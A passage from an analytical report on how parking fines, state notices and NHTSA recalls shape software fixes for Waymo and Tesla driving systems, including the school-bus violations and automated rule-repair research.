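At $2 per car per day, the fines are small for a subsidiary of Alphabet. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, told reporters that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". A profit-minded company would still have reason to avoid the fines if doing so cost less than paying them. At the 2026 rate, San Francisco's fines come to about $870,000 a year. If a one-time software repair could end them without any loss of service, it would probably pay for itself quickly.

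The more likely obstacle is that legal parking makes the service worse, because the car has to circle the block or the passenger has to walk. The company's choice then depends on the expected fine for each illegal stop. If officers ticket one illegal stop in fifty, the expected fine is $2.30, and a company might reasonably decide that a detour and an annoyed passenger would cost more. If they ticketed one in ten, the expected fine would be about $11.50, which is more than most detours would cost. The true ticketing rate is unknown, but Waymo could estimate it by comparing its logs with the city's parking rules.

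Three locations account for 15% of the tickets. Electrek reports 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf; 369 at 150 Beach Street; and 288 along a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District. The North Point address averaged about one ticket a day for eighteen months. At the average fine, those tickets cost around $66,000, slightly more than all of Waymo's San Francisco parking fines in 2024.

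Waymo could presumably stop the tickets at one address without retraining a model, by marking the spot on its map as closed to pickups and drop-offs. If it hasn't, the location may be worth a ticket a day to Waymo, which would mean the fines are too low, or the tickets may never have reached anyone who could change the map. It's also possible that Waymo did close the spot at some point and the tickets stopped. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but the dates of the 577 tickets would show whether the tickets stopped.

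Information from citations may not reach Waymo's engineers. Waymo pays its citations through a fleet program run by San Francisco's transportation agency (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). The program makes payment easier but could also make tickets easier for engineers to overlook, although Waymo says it also works with the program on the parking problem. Maxwell also describes a Waymo car that drove around the city in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windshield, which a human driver would have noticed.

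Waymo has not said publicly whether its engineers trace parking tickets back to the cars' logs. Its public answer is that its driving system "continues to learn from every mile traveled", which is a general statement about the fleet and doesn't establish that anyone uses tickets to correct the software.

### Tow-away zones in Austin

Austin's records are much smaller but show more about the kind of mistake involved. The city issued Waymo 83 parking citations, with $9,325 in fines, between the fleet's arrival in 2024 and the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports that 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones and attributes the pattern to a fault in the software that all the cars share. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) gives the same count. Dnistran's *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* lists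 63, along with 13 citations for unpaid meters and 9 for double parking. Those categories add up to 85, so some citations may list two violations.

A shared fault is a plausible explanation, but the citations alone don't prove it. Tow-away zones may be where Austin's parking officers spend their time, or where passengers most want to get out. But these zones have fixed locations and hours, and a company that maps every curb before starting service should be able to record both. These violations look like some of the easiest in the records to fix.

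Dnistran reports that Waymo had paid $7,433 of its fines in Austin and still owed $1,892, and that two cases had been dismissed through a plea bargain. A spokesperson said that the company reviews every citation and may contest those it considers mistaken. Waymo's statement doesn't address the more important question of whether reviewers pass the citations on to engineers.

Austin's average fine, $112, is almost the same as San Francisco's, but San Francisco's 2026 ticket rate per car was at least fifteen times higher. Austin issued between 0.2 and 0.4 tickets per car per year, depending on how quickly the fleet grew to about 200 cars. Since the software is normally the same in both cities, most of that gap must come from differences in how much legal curb space they have, how many trips each car makes, and how often officers check. A raw count of tickets is therefore a poor measure of how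 well a driverless car parks, and a change over time within one city is better evidence, provided that enforcement stays about the same.

### Errors and trade-offs

Whether a citation needs a fine to change a car's behavior probably depends on why the car broke the rule. Sometimes the software is wrong, as when it mistakes a tow-away zone for a legal space. Because it detects no error, it may not flag the stop for review. An officer's ticket then provides an outside judgment, missing from the log, that the stop was illegal. This is useful even without a fine if the ticket reaches the right engineer.

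In other cases, the company already knows that its cars break the rule. If Waymo lets a car double-park for thirty seconds because there is nowhere else to drop a passenger, its engineers learn nothing from a ticket. Only the cost of the fines can change their decision, and San Francisco's fines appear to be too low or too rare. Higher fines would help, as would more frequent tickets at the worst addresses. The city could also solve part of the problem by marking a legal drop-off zone on North Point Street.

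California's notice is better suited than a parking ticket to correcting errors, because the company must read the officer's report and forward it to the DMV, which can then ask for the software version and the remedy. Where obeying the law would slow the service down, a notice will probably have little effect unless the company believes its permit is at risk.

The DMV could test this now that companies have to report their mileage every quarter. It could calculate notices per million miles for each type of violation and see which types decline after the first notices arrive. If illegal U-turns became rare while blocked bus lanes stayed as common as before, that would suggest that information alone had corrected the errors and that fines were needed to reduce the remaining violations.

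## Recalls and software updates

A company that receives a parking ticket or a notice of noncompliance can handle it without changing its software. The company has less choice in a recall, because once a manufacturer has told NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, federal law requires it to fix every affected vehicle free of charge. But a software repair is usually an update that the company could have sent without a recall, and sometimes the company has already sent it.

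### What counts as a safety defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets NHTSA take action against vehicles whose design, construction or performance creates an unreasonable risk of crashes. The Act doesn't list defects, but in a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. The Act also covers vehicle equipment, and Waymo files recalls for its driving software as equipment.

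NHTSA can treat a traffic violation as a sign of crash risk, even though this definition doesn't mention traffic law and the agency has no power to enforce the states' rules of the road. When Tesla recalled software in 2023 that sometimes broke traffic rules, the agency reasoned that crossing intersections in "an unlawful or unpredictable manner" makes a crash more likely, as InsideEVs reported. NHTSA doesn't have to wait for a crash. A year earlier, Tesla had recalled software that rolled through stop signs, although the company knew of no collisions.

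The need to show crash risk also limits what recalls can address. A robotaxi that runs red lights clearly qualifies, but recalls are unlikely to do much about the parking tickets robotaxis get in San Francisco, because overstaying a meter probably doesn't create a crash risk.

NHTSA has a harder case against the systems that Tesla sells to the public, because they require constant driver supervision and Tesla can argue that an attentive driver would have prevented the violation. NHTSA answers in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that the software may act so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it. It is much easier to show that a robotaxi's traffic violation reflects a defect, because there is no driver to blame.

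### How an investigation leads to a recall

NHTSA's investigators work from owners' complaints, media reports and the crash reports that companies must file. Anyone can also petition the agency to investigate. The agency then has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, and granting it opens a formal investigation (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). A petition alleging that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones reached the agency on September 23, 2026, so a decision is due around January 21, 2027. The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied three video links.

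A formal investigation normally starts as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the company detailed questions. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version involved in each incident, a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and a description of every software change that might relate to the fault. It also asked how many miles customers had driven with the system on, an exposure figure that outsiders usually lack.

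If the agency is still concerned, it can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and compares the product with competitors' products. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, says NHTSA must take this step before it can pursue a recall. But companies often file a recall sooner. Tesla gave up its rolling stops after two meetings with the agency, and Waymo issued its recall over gates and chains after a preliminary evaluation.

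If a company refuses to recall its product, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the company's objections at a public meeting, and then order it to notify owners and provide a remedy. The company can contest the order in federal court, where the agency has to prove its case. The remedy can be a repair, a replacement, a refund for equipment or, rarely, a repurchase of the car, according to The Auto Channel's *Official Detailed NHTSA Recall Summary February 26, 2024* (2024). The company designs any software repair itself, but NHTSA can later challenge it as inadequate.

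NHTSA seldom has to issue such an order, so nearly all recalls are "voluntary", meaning only that the company filed before the agency forced it to. Tesla agreed to both of its 2023 recalls discussed below "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise also disputed the need for its 2024 braking recall but agreed to it, and that NHTSA closed its investigation. Even a company that thinks it is right may agree to a recall to avoid another year of questions followed by a public fight.

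### Reports and penalties

A manufacturer that decides a safety defect exists has five working days to file a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal rules that requires it. The report must identify the product, estimate how many units have the defect, describe the defect and its risk, list the events that led to the decision, and explain the remedy. NHTSA then publishes the report.

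The form also has a field for the cause, but companies can enter "NR", for "not reported". Tesla did this in both of its 2023 reports, and Waymo did it for its gate-and-chain recall, so those reports describe what the cars did wrong but not why.

A company has further duties after the filing. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), a letter to Waymo, reminds the company that it may not sell a product with a declared defect, or put it into commerce, before applying the remedy. The letter also mentions eight quarterly progress reports.

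A company that answers NHTSA's questions late or incompletely risks a civil penalty. NHTSA warned Tesla that each violation can cost $27,874 a day, up to a legal maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At that rate, one unanswered question would take more than thirteen years to reach the maximum. Failing to carry out a required recall could cost far more, because the law counts each vehicle as a separate violation. For the 1,212 cars in Waymo's gate-and-chain recall, the limit would be about $34 million, or 35 times the fines on all its San Francisco parking tickets from January 2025 to mid-July 2026. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

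The five-day deadline runs from the company's own decision that a defect exists, so a company that wants more time can put off deciding. NHTSA holds that the five days start when the company knew or should have known about the defect, but proving when that was usually requires internal documents.

### How Tesla dropped its rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a function called "rolling stop" to some customers testing Full Self-Driving Beta, or FSD Beta, its driver-assistance software for city streets. The function let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had switched the option on, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do much the same at empty intersections, but it is illegal.

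Tesla met NHTSA about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to disable it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed a week later, covers 53,822 cars and schedules the update for early February. Republished recall data in *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* show a 100% completion rate.

Enforcement almost certainly caused this change. The function had been on the road for fifteen months, Tesla had designed it deliberately, and the company knew of no crashes or complaints that would have given it another reason to act. The repair was also unusually simple, because the function had written conditions and engineers could switch it off, presumably without retraining anything.

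In January 2023, within a year of Tesla disabling the rolling stop, NHTSA raised four concerns about FSD Beta, including how long cars stayed still at stop signs when nobody else was around. The others were yellow lights, changes in speed limits, and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. That change had removed one deliberate rule, but it hadn't settled how the software should behave at every stop sign.

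### The two recalls of 2023

NHTSA asked Tesla to address the four concerns by filing a recall, and Tesla agreed two weeks later. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla recalled 362,758 cars and promised an update "in the coming weeks". It described the defect as software that could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers stepped in. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had pressured the company.

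Unlike an ordinary software update, a recall creates a public record of the fault and a legal duty to fix it. Tesla also had to write to owners, in its *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect" related to safety exists, even though it had told NHTSA that it disagreed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong", as quoted in Carsales' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles* (2023). He has a point about the word, since no car had to return to a dealer.

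The second recall concerned inattentive drivers. Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver watches the road. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. By August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

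NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why the agency blamed the design as well as the drivers. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with sufficient data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Many of the drivers who crashed had still passed Autopilot's attention checks. Compared with competing products, Autopilot had weak checks and few limits on where drivers could use it. This reasoning fits the 1975 court ruling that foreseeable misuse can reveal a defect.

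Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), it covered 2,031,220 cars. The remedy made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched the system on or approached traffic lights, and suspended drivers from the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had counted 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, as remedied, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is high for privately owned cars, but it measures only whether the cars received the software.

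It is much less clear whether the software helped. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without mileage and a comparison with the period before the update. The agency's own tests are stronger evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, with the camera that watches the driver covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

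More than two and a half years after opening this inquiry, NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed it or published a conclusion about whether the remedy is good enough.

### Traffic violations again

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which the company now labels "Supervised". The agency estimated that 2,882,566 cars had the software, and it had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most reports, cars entered intersections on a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. In some, cars drove straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the faults that the February 2023 recall was supposed to fix.

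The return of this fault doesn't prove that the 2023 remedy failed. About eight times as many cars now had the software, so there were far more chances for a violation. Tesla had also replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a learned model in 2024. If the 2023 remedy was a written rule, that change may have removed it. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has said publicly whether it did.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had already "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". Tesla may have corrected its map or adjusted the software for that location, neither of which required a recall. But a quick local repair can hide a wider fault by stopping the incidents that would have revealed it.

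This practice may explain why, in December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every update related to the violations and to state, for each one, whether it would file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons. The agency had raised a similar issue about Autopilot, after Tesla sent out updates that seemed to address the same safety concerns as the recall but weren't part of it. Developers of driving software improve it constantly, and the law doesn't clearly distinguish improving a product from repairing a defect. A company has good reason to call a change an improvement, since this avoids a recall filing and news coverage.

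The violations inquiry still seems to be at the preliminary stage. In February 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to submit data on individual incidents (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026), and it does not appear to have upgraded or closed the inquiry since.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how the software handles glare, fog and dust. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars. The agency had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that Tesla had already developed an update for the problem, but that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still waiting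 for answers in August, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

Investigations this long work for parts like brake pedals, which stay the same for years. But Tesla could release new driving software many times in the seventeen months before the upgrade, so few cars may still be running the faulty release by the time investigators understand the fault.

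### Do recalls cause repairs or record them?

The dates in the four recall reports show how differently the same procedure can work.

| Recall | NHTSA's first step | Recall filed | When the cars got the remedy | Cause reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stops | Meeting, January 10, 2022 | January 27, 2022 | Planned from early February 2022 | Yes, deliberate design |
| Tesla FSD Beta | Request for a recall, January 25, 2023 | February 15, 2023 | Planned for the following weeks | No |
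| Tesla Autopilot | Investigation, August 13, 2021 | December 12, 2023 | Planned from about December 12, 2023 | No |
| Waymo gates and chains | Investigation, May 13, 2024 | May 12, 2025 | November 7 to December 26, 2024 | No |

In the Tesla cases, NHTSA raised a concern, Tesla agreed to a recall, and most or all of the cars got the update afterward. The agency's pressure probably caused those changes, whatever their quality. Waymo finished its repairs four and a half months before it filed the recall, so the filing itself can't have caused them.

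The fault was that Waymo's cars sometimes ran into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA first asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on December 11, 2024. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified these collisions as "an area for improvement" and was working on updates when the investigation began. Waymo says its November 7 release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of a collision, but gives no rates. The last collision happened while Waymo was still rolling out that release, and the company doesn't state which version the car was running.

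On May 1, 2025, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Waymo owned all 1,212 cars and had already fixed them, so it had no customers to notify, dealers to instruct or repairs to schedule. Most of the recall procedure exists to reach cars that other people own, so most of it was unnecessary here. Waymo's school-bus recall also came after the fix had reached the fleet, but its flood recall came before the permanent fix was ready.

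Defenders of these recalls could point to the investigation, which began almost six months before the November release. From May 2024, Waymo knew that NHTSA was counting its collisions with gates and that it would have to explain each new one. Even if engineers were already working on the problem, this scrutiny probably made it harder for managers to reassign them. A company that expects to file a recall also has a strong reason to finish the repair first, so that it can announce the fault and the fix together. A repair made before the recall filing is therefore what we would expect whether the threat of a recall worked or the company would have fixed the fault anyway.

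The filing also matters after the repair. Waymo has formally declared all its driverless software from before November 7, 2024 defective, so it presumably couldn't return to an older release without breaking the law. If the collisions continue, NHTSA has a specific claim to test, as it did when it questioned the Autopilot and school-bus remedies. And because a false account could bring penalties or prosecution, Waymo's history of the repair deserves more trust than a company blog post.

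A recall can also make the cause of a fault public, so that competitors and other regulators can check for it elsewhere. Waymo's gate-and-chain report does this badly, because it attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, which covers almost everything a driving system does. Its school-bus report was much more useful because it identified the release that introduced the fault and explained how a change in predictions had caused the software to err. NHTSA could make recalls that come after the repair more useful by refusing to accept "NR" as the cause.

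Pressure from the investigation is the most important part of the defense and the hardest to verify. Waymo benefits from saying that the work was already under way, but this is plausible, since hitting gates damages its cars and worries its passengers. Internal records would show when engineers started, what priority they gave the work, and whether that priority changed after May 13, 2024. NHTSA already asks Tesla for the date and reason for each relevant software change. If it asked every operator and published the answers, outsiders could compare how quickly companies repair faults under investigation and other faults.

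## Where the remedy is made: model, rule, operating scope or staff

A company that recalls its software can retrain a model, change a written rule, narrow the operating scope or change what its staff do. Waymo did not mention retraining in its school-bus, flood or freeway recall reports, although it may have retrained models in the same releases. Its choice of remedy seems to have depended mostly on what had gone wrong and how quickly the violations had to stop, and much less on the sanction it faced. The school-bus case shows this best, because the violations continued after the first repair and at least one involved human error.

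### Two goals in conflict

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on October 17 with a notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), that lists a single media report as evidence. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

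Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA, gives the same date for the first known event caused by the fault. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody cited the car. This may be the Atlanta incident, but Waymo doesn't name the city, and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped first.

Most of the fleet had received the faulty August release only about a week earlier, in mid-September. Its new predictions made the goal of staying still while a school bus's stop arm was out conflict with the goal of keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. When a waiting car seemed to be blocking the bus, the software prioritized getting out of the way.

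The repair reversed that order, so staying still for the bus now comes first. Waymo doesn't say how its engineers did this. They could have edited a written priority, changed a numerical weight in the planning software, or retrained a model. A small change is more likely, because engineers identified the fault in October and the first cars had the fix on November 5. Waymo also seems to have kept the new prediction method. However, the same release contained "other enhancements" to behavior around stopped school buses, which could have included retrained models.

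It's hard to say which kind of pressure led to the repair. Waymo's monitoring caught the first event on September 22, the first related citation came on September 25, NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, and Waymo decided to send out the fix on October 30. Waymo says its engineers found the fault while analyzing a rise in the rate of such events. That is plausible, but the federal investigation would have made them look harder.

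The decision to file a recall is easier to trace. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. The email may have prompted that decision, but it can't have prompted the repair, because every affected car already had the fix when the email was sent.

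### Violations the recall does not explain

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. They recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault across all its cities, the earliest from September 25. If the district issued a citation for every violation, at least seven of Austin's are missing from Waymo's count.

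Some of those seven may have happened before the faulty release reached most cars, and others may have had a different cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The fault in the recall explains why a car would stop and then go, but a car that never stops may not have recognized the bus or its signals, and changing the order of two goals would not fix that.

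At $300 each, 19 tickets would cost only $5,700. Human drivers appear to have responded to the same cameras, since Austin's illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to just over 7,000, and Hafezizadeh cited a drop in repeat offenders. But Waymo's cars kept passing buses illegally while its engineers looked for the fault.

The district complained on November 20 that Waymo's fix wasn't working. Five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But Waymo didn't finish sending out the update until November 17, and all five violations happened by November 14, so those cars may not have had it yet. The five violations are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early than that the update failed.

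A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then. The district's police chief said it showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns", as quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, an increase of five in two months that included the winter holidays. The pace was slower than in the autumn, but the problem was far from fixed.

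The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Restricting the operating scope this way would have prevented nearly all the violations immediately, whatever their cause. Waymo refused, believing that the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that was true, it doesn't answer the district's objection, because driving better than humans doesn't exempt the cars from a law that human drivers are ticketed for breaking.

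In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and school buses for testing. The district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This is the best public hint that retraining was part of the remedy, because engineers would need recordings of bus lights to train a model to recognize them, but not to change which of two goals takes priority. However, they could have used the recordings only for testing. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the session.

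NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on November 6, 2026. It covers 2,895 cars and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the known incidents came after the fix, but that alone proves little, because the period after the fix is much longer and the fleet has grown. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

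Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, a claim that St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. A lack of citations means more in Austin than in most cities, because a camera there can record a violation without a police officer nearby. If the claim is right, some later change probably worked where the recall remedy had not been enough, but Waymo hasn't said publicly what that change was.

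### The remote agent's answer

The federal account of one violation in January shows why a better driving model may not be enough. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed:

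1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human-driven cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human-driven car passed the bus.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. These facts are preliminary. The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026 and had not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have had a poor view, or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was inactive.

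Retraining the planning model to wait for school buses would not have prevented this violation, since the car did wait until a person gave it wrong information. Retraining the perception model to recognize the signals with more confidence might have made the car's request for help unnecessary. But some scenes will always be uncertain, so Waymo also has to improve how it handles these requests.

Waymo could train its agents on school-bus law and signals, split the question they answer into two, or show them a close-up of the stop arm. It could also write a rule that keeps the car stopped if its own sensors detect an extended arm, even when an agent answers "No", or a rule that requires a second agent to agree. Requiring a second agent would be slow. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars wait until an agent answers their request, and that response times grew during the San Francisco blackout, when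 requests far exceeded their usual volume. Asking two agents about every doubtful bus would add to the load on a staff of about 70.

NHTSA had identified this weak point before the January violation. In a December 3, 2025 letter, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which an agent could let a car proceed. The agency also defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which seems broad enough to cover the software that remote agents use. The recall covered only the driving software in the cars, so a regulator that checked only whether every car had received the update would have missed the January problem.

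The same kind of error could occur at other companies. In responses published by Senator Markey's office, Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, said its remote specialists give "additional human context" when a truck sends a request. A system that relies on such context needs some protection in case a specialist gives a wrong answer.

### Keeping cars away from floods

According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the car in the April 2026 flood case was on a 40 mph road when it detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. The fault affected all 3,791 recalled cars on higher-speed roads, across both generations of Waymo's driving system.

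A rule that tells the car to stop for any possible flood could cause a rear-end crash if the car stops suddenly on a fast road for a harmless puddle. The car therefore has to judge the water's depth, which is hard to see from the surface. This is presumably why the permanent repair took longer than the same-day limits on where the cars could drive.

Those limits kept the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo decided on a recall four days after the incident and filed it on May 6. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

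A limit like this depends on the map and the forecast, so it can miss a road flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day. It also takes service away from passengers whose roads turn out to be dry, which gives Waymo a commercial reason to finish the software repair. The report's chronology shows no sanction before the limits. Waymo may have acted quickly because it feared one, or because a lost car and a frightening video were reason enough.

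### When a written rule is enough

A written rule can end a violation if the car already detects the relevant facts, engineers can state the right response in advance, and the rule doesn't conflict with a more important one. Tesla's rolling stops met all three conditions, since the software already detected the stop sign and Tesla only had to stop allowing the car to roll through. Known tow-away zones are similar, because engineers can mark them on the map.

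The original school-bus fault also seems to have met those conditions. The cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had usually recognized it, and "stay still while the arm is out" is a clear instruction. But the rule depends on learned perception, so if the model mistakes a stop arm for part of the bus's bodywork, the rule won't take effect, however strictly it is written. To fix that, engineers then need to train the model on new examples, such as buses from other manufacturers, lights seen in low sun, or arms half hidden by a passing truck.

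New training examples are also necessary when the right response depends on what other people will do. Merging into heavy traffic, for example, requires judging which driver will leave a gap. Engineers could write thousands of rules for this and still miss common cases, which is the main reason driving companies moved to learned models. Waymo retrains on driving that its Critic has flagged to improve this kind of behavior.

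The choice also depends on the system's design. Waymo can put a rule in the separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory. Since Tesla switched to a learned model, its engineers may have no line of code that controls how the car treats a turn-only lane. Tesla can still correct a map or limit the model's output, as it may have done at the Maryland intersection, but it would probably have to retrain the model to change the car's general behavior.

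### Writing repairs automatically

Researchers have tested how much rules can change a system's behavior without retraining. In *FIXDRIVE*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built a program that turns the log of a violation into a new driving rule. They tested it in simulation on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

The program first finds out when things went wrong. It takes a traffic law written as a formula and computes how close the car came to breaking it. For a speed limit of 60 km/h, the score is

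ρ = min over all moments t of (60 − speed at t)

A car that never exceeds 50 km/h scores 10, and a score of zero or less is a violation. The program finds the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, when the score first falls to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 5, the near miss comes when the car reaches 55 km/h.

The program then sends pictures of the two moments and the text of the law to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which proposes a rule in a simple language made for driving. One such rule sets a planning speed of 30 km/h in a junction if the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 meters. Such rules change settings in Apollo's planner, such as speed or following distance, but don't change its learned models. The researchers then replay the scenario to check whether the violation still occurs.

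Sun and colleagues generated 20 repairs for each of eight scenarios:

| Problem | Runs that passed before the repair | Proposed repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Driving too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% |
| Entering an intersection on red | 0% | 100% |
| Turning left at a stop sign without yielding | 0% | 50% |
| Approaching a junction with a traffic jam | 0% | 50% |
| Entering an intersection on yellow | 20% | 45% |
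| Failing to yield to straight-moving traffic on green | 0% | 30% |
| Getting stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 20% |
| Failing to overtake a stationary vehicle | 0% | 15% |

The repairs worked every time for red lights and for speed in bad weather, where the law is clear and the car can detect when it applies. They worked least often for overtaking and getting around obstacles, which require more judgment. Eight scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, though we would expect this one. Each attempt took under 15 minutes and cost about 8 cents, so engineers can discard the failures and try again, which makes a low success rate less of a problem.

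An older method, REDriver, corrects a car's planned path at the last moment if the path is about to break a law. It failed in every run of four scenarios. When the car failed to yield on green, Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would not be in its way, and REDriver relied on the same prediction. Waymo's checking layer could have a similar weakness, because it can reject a path that passes an extended stop arm only if the software has detected the arm.

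Sun and colleagues also tested for side effects by applying all 22 of their repair programs to 269 standard scenarios. Apollo completed 253 scenarios with the repairs and 244 without. Accidents fell from nine to eight, and the repairs caused no new ones. These results are encouraging, but 269 simulated trips are very few compared with the millions of miles a commercial fleet drives each week.

An engineer should still read the generated repairs. The repair for failing to yield on green, for example, included a second rule about how far from a red light to stop, which has no obvious connection to the violation. The extra rule did no harm in the tests, but on a real fleet many such additions could accumulate and eventually conflict. The method also needs a planner with named settings to adjust, such as "yield distance", which a single end-to-end model may not have.

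### Why a retrained model can bring faults back

Retraining can correct behavior that nobody knows how to write a rule for, but its effects are harder to contain because the same parameters influence many kinds of driving. If engineers train a model on thousands of new clips of stopped school buses, it may learn to wait longer for them but also start waiting behind parked tour buses or garbage trucks with flashing lights. It may also get worse at handling situations that the new clips don't include, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

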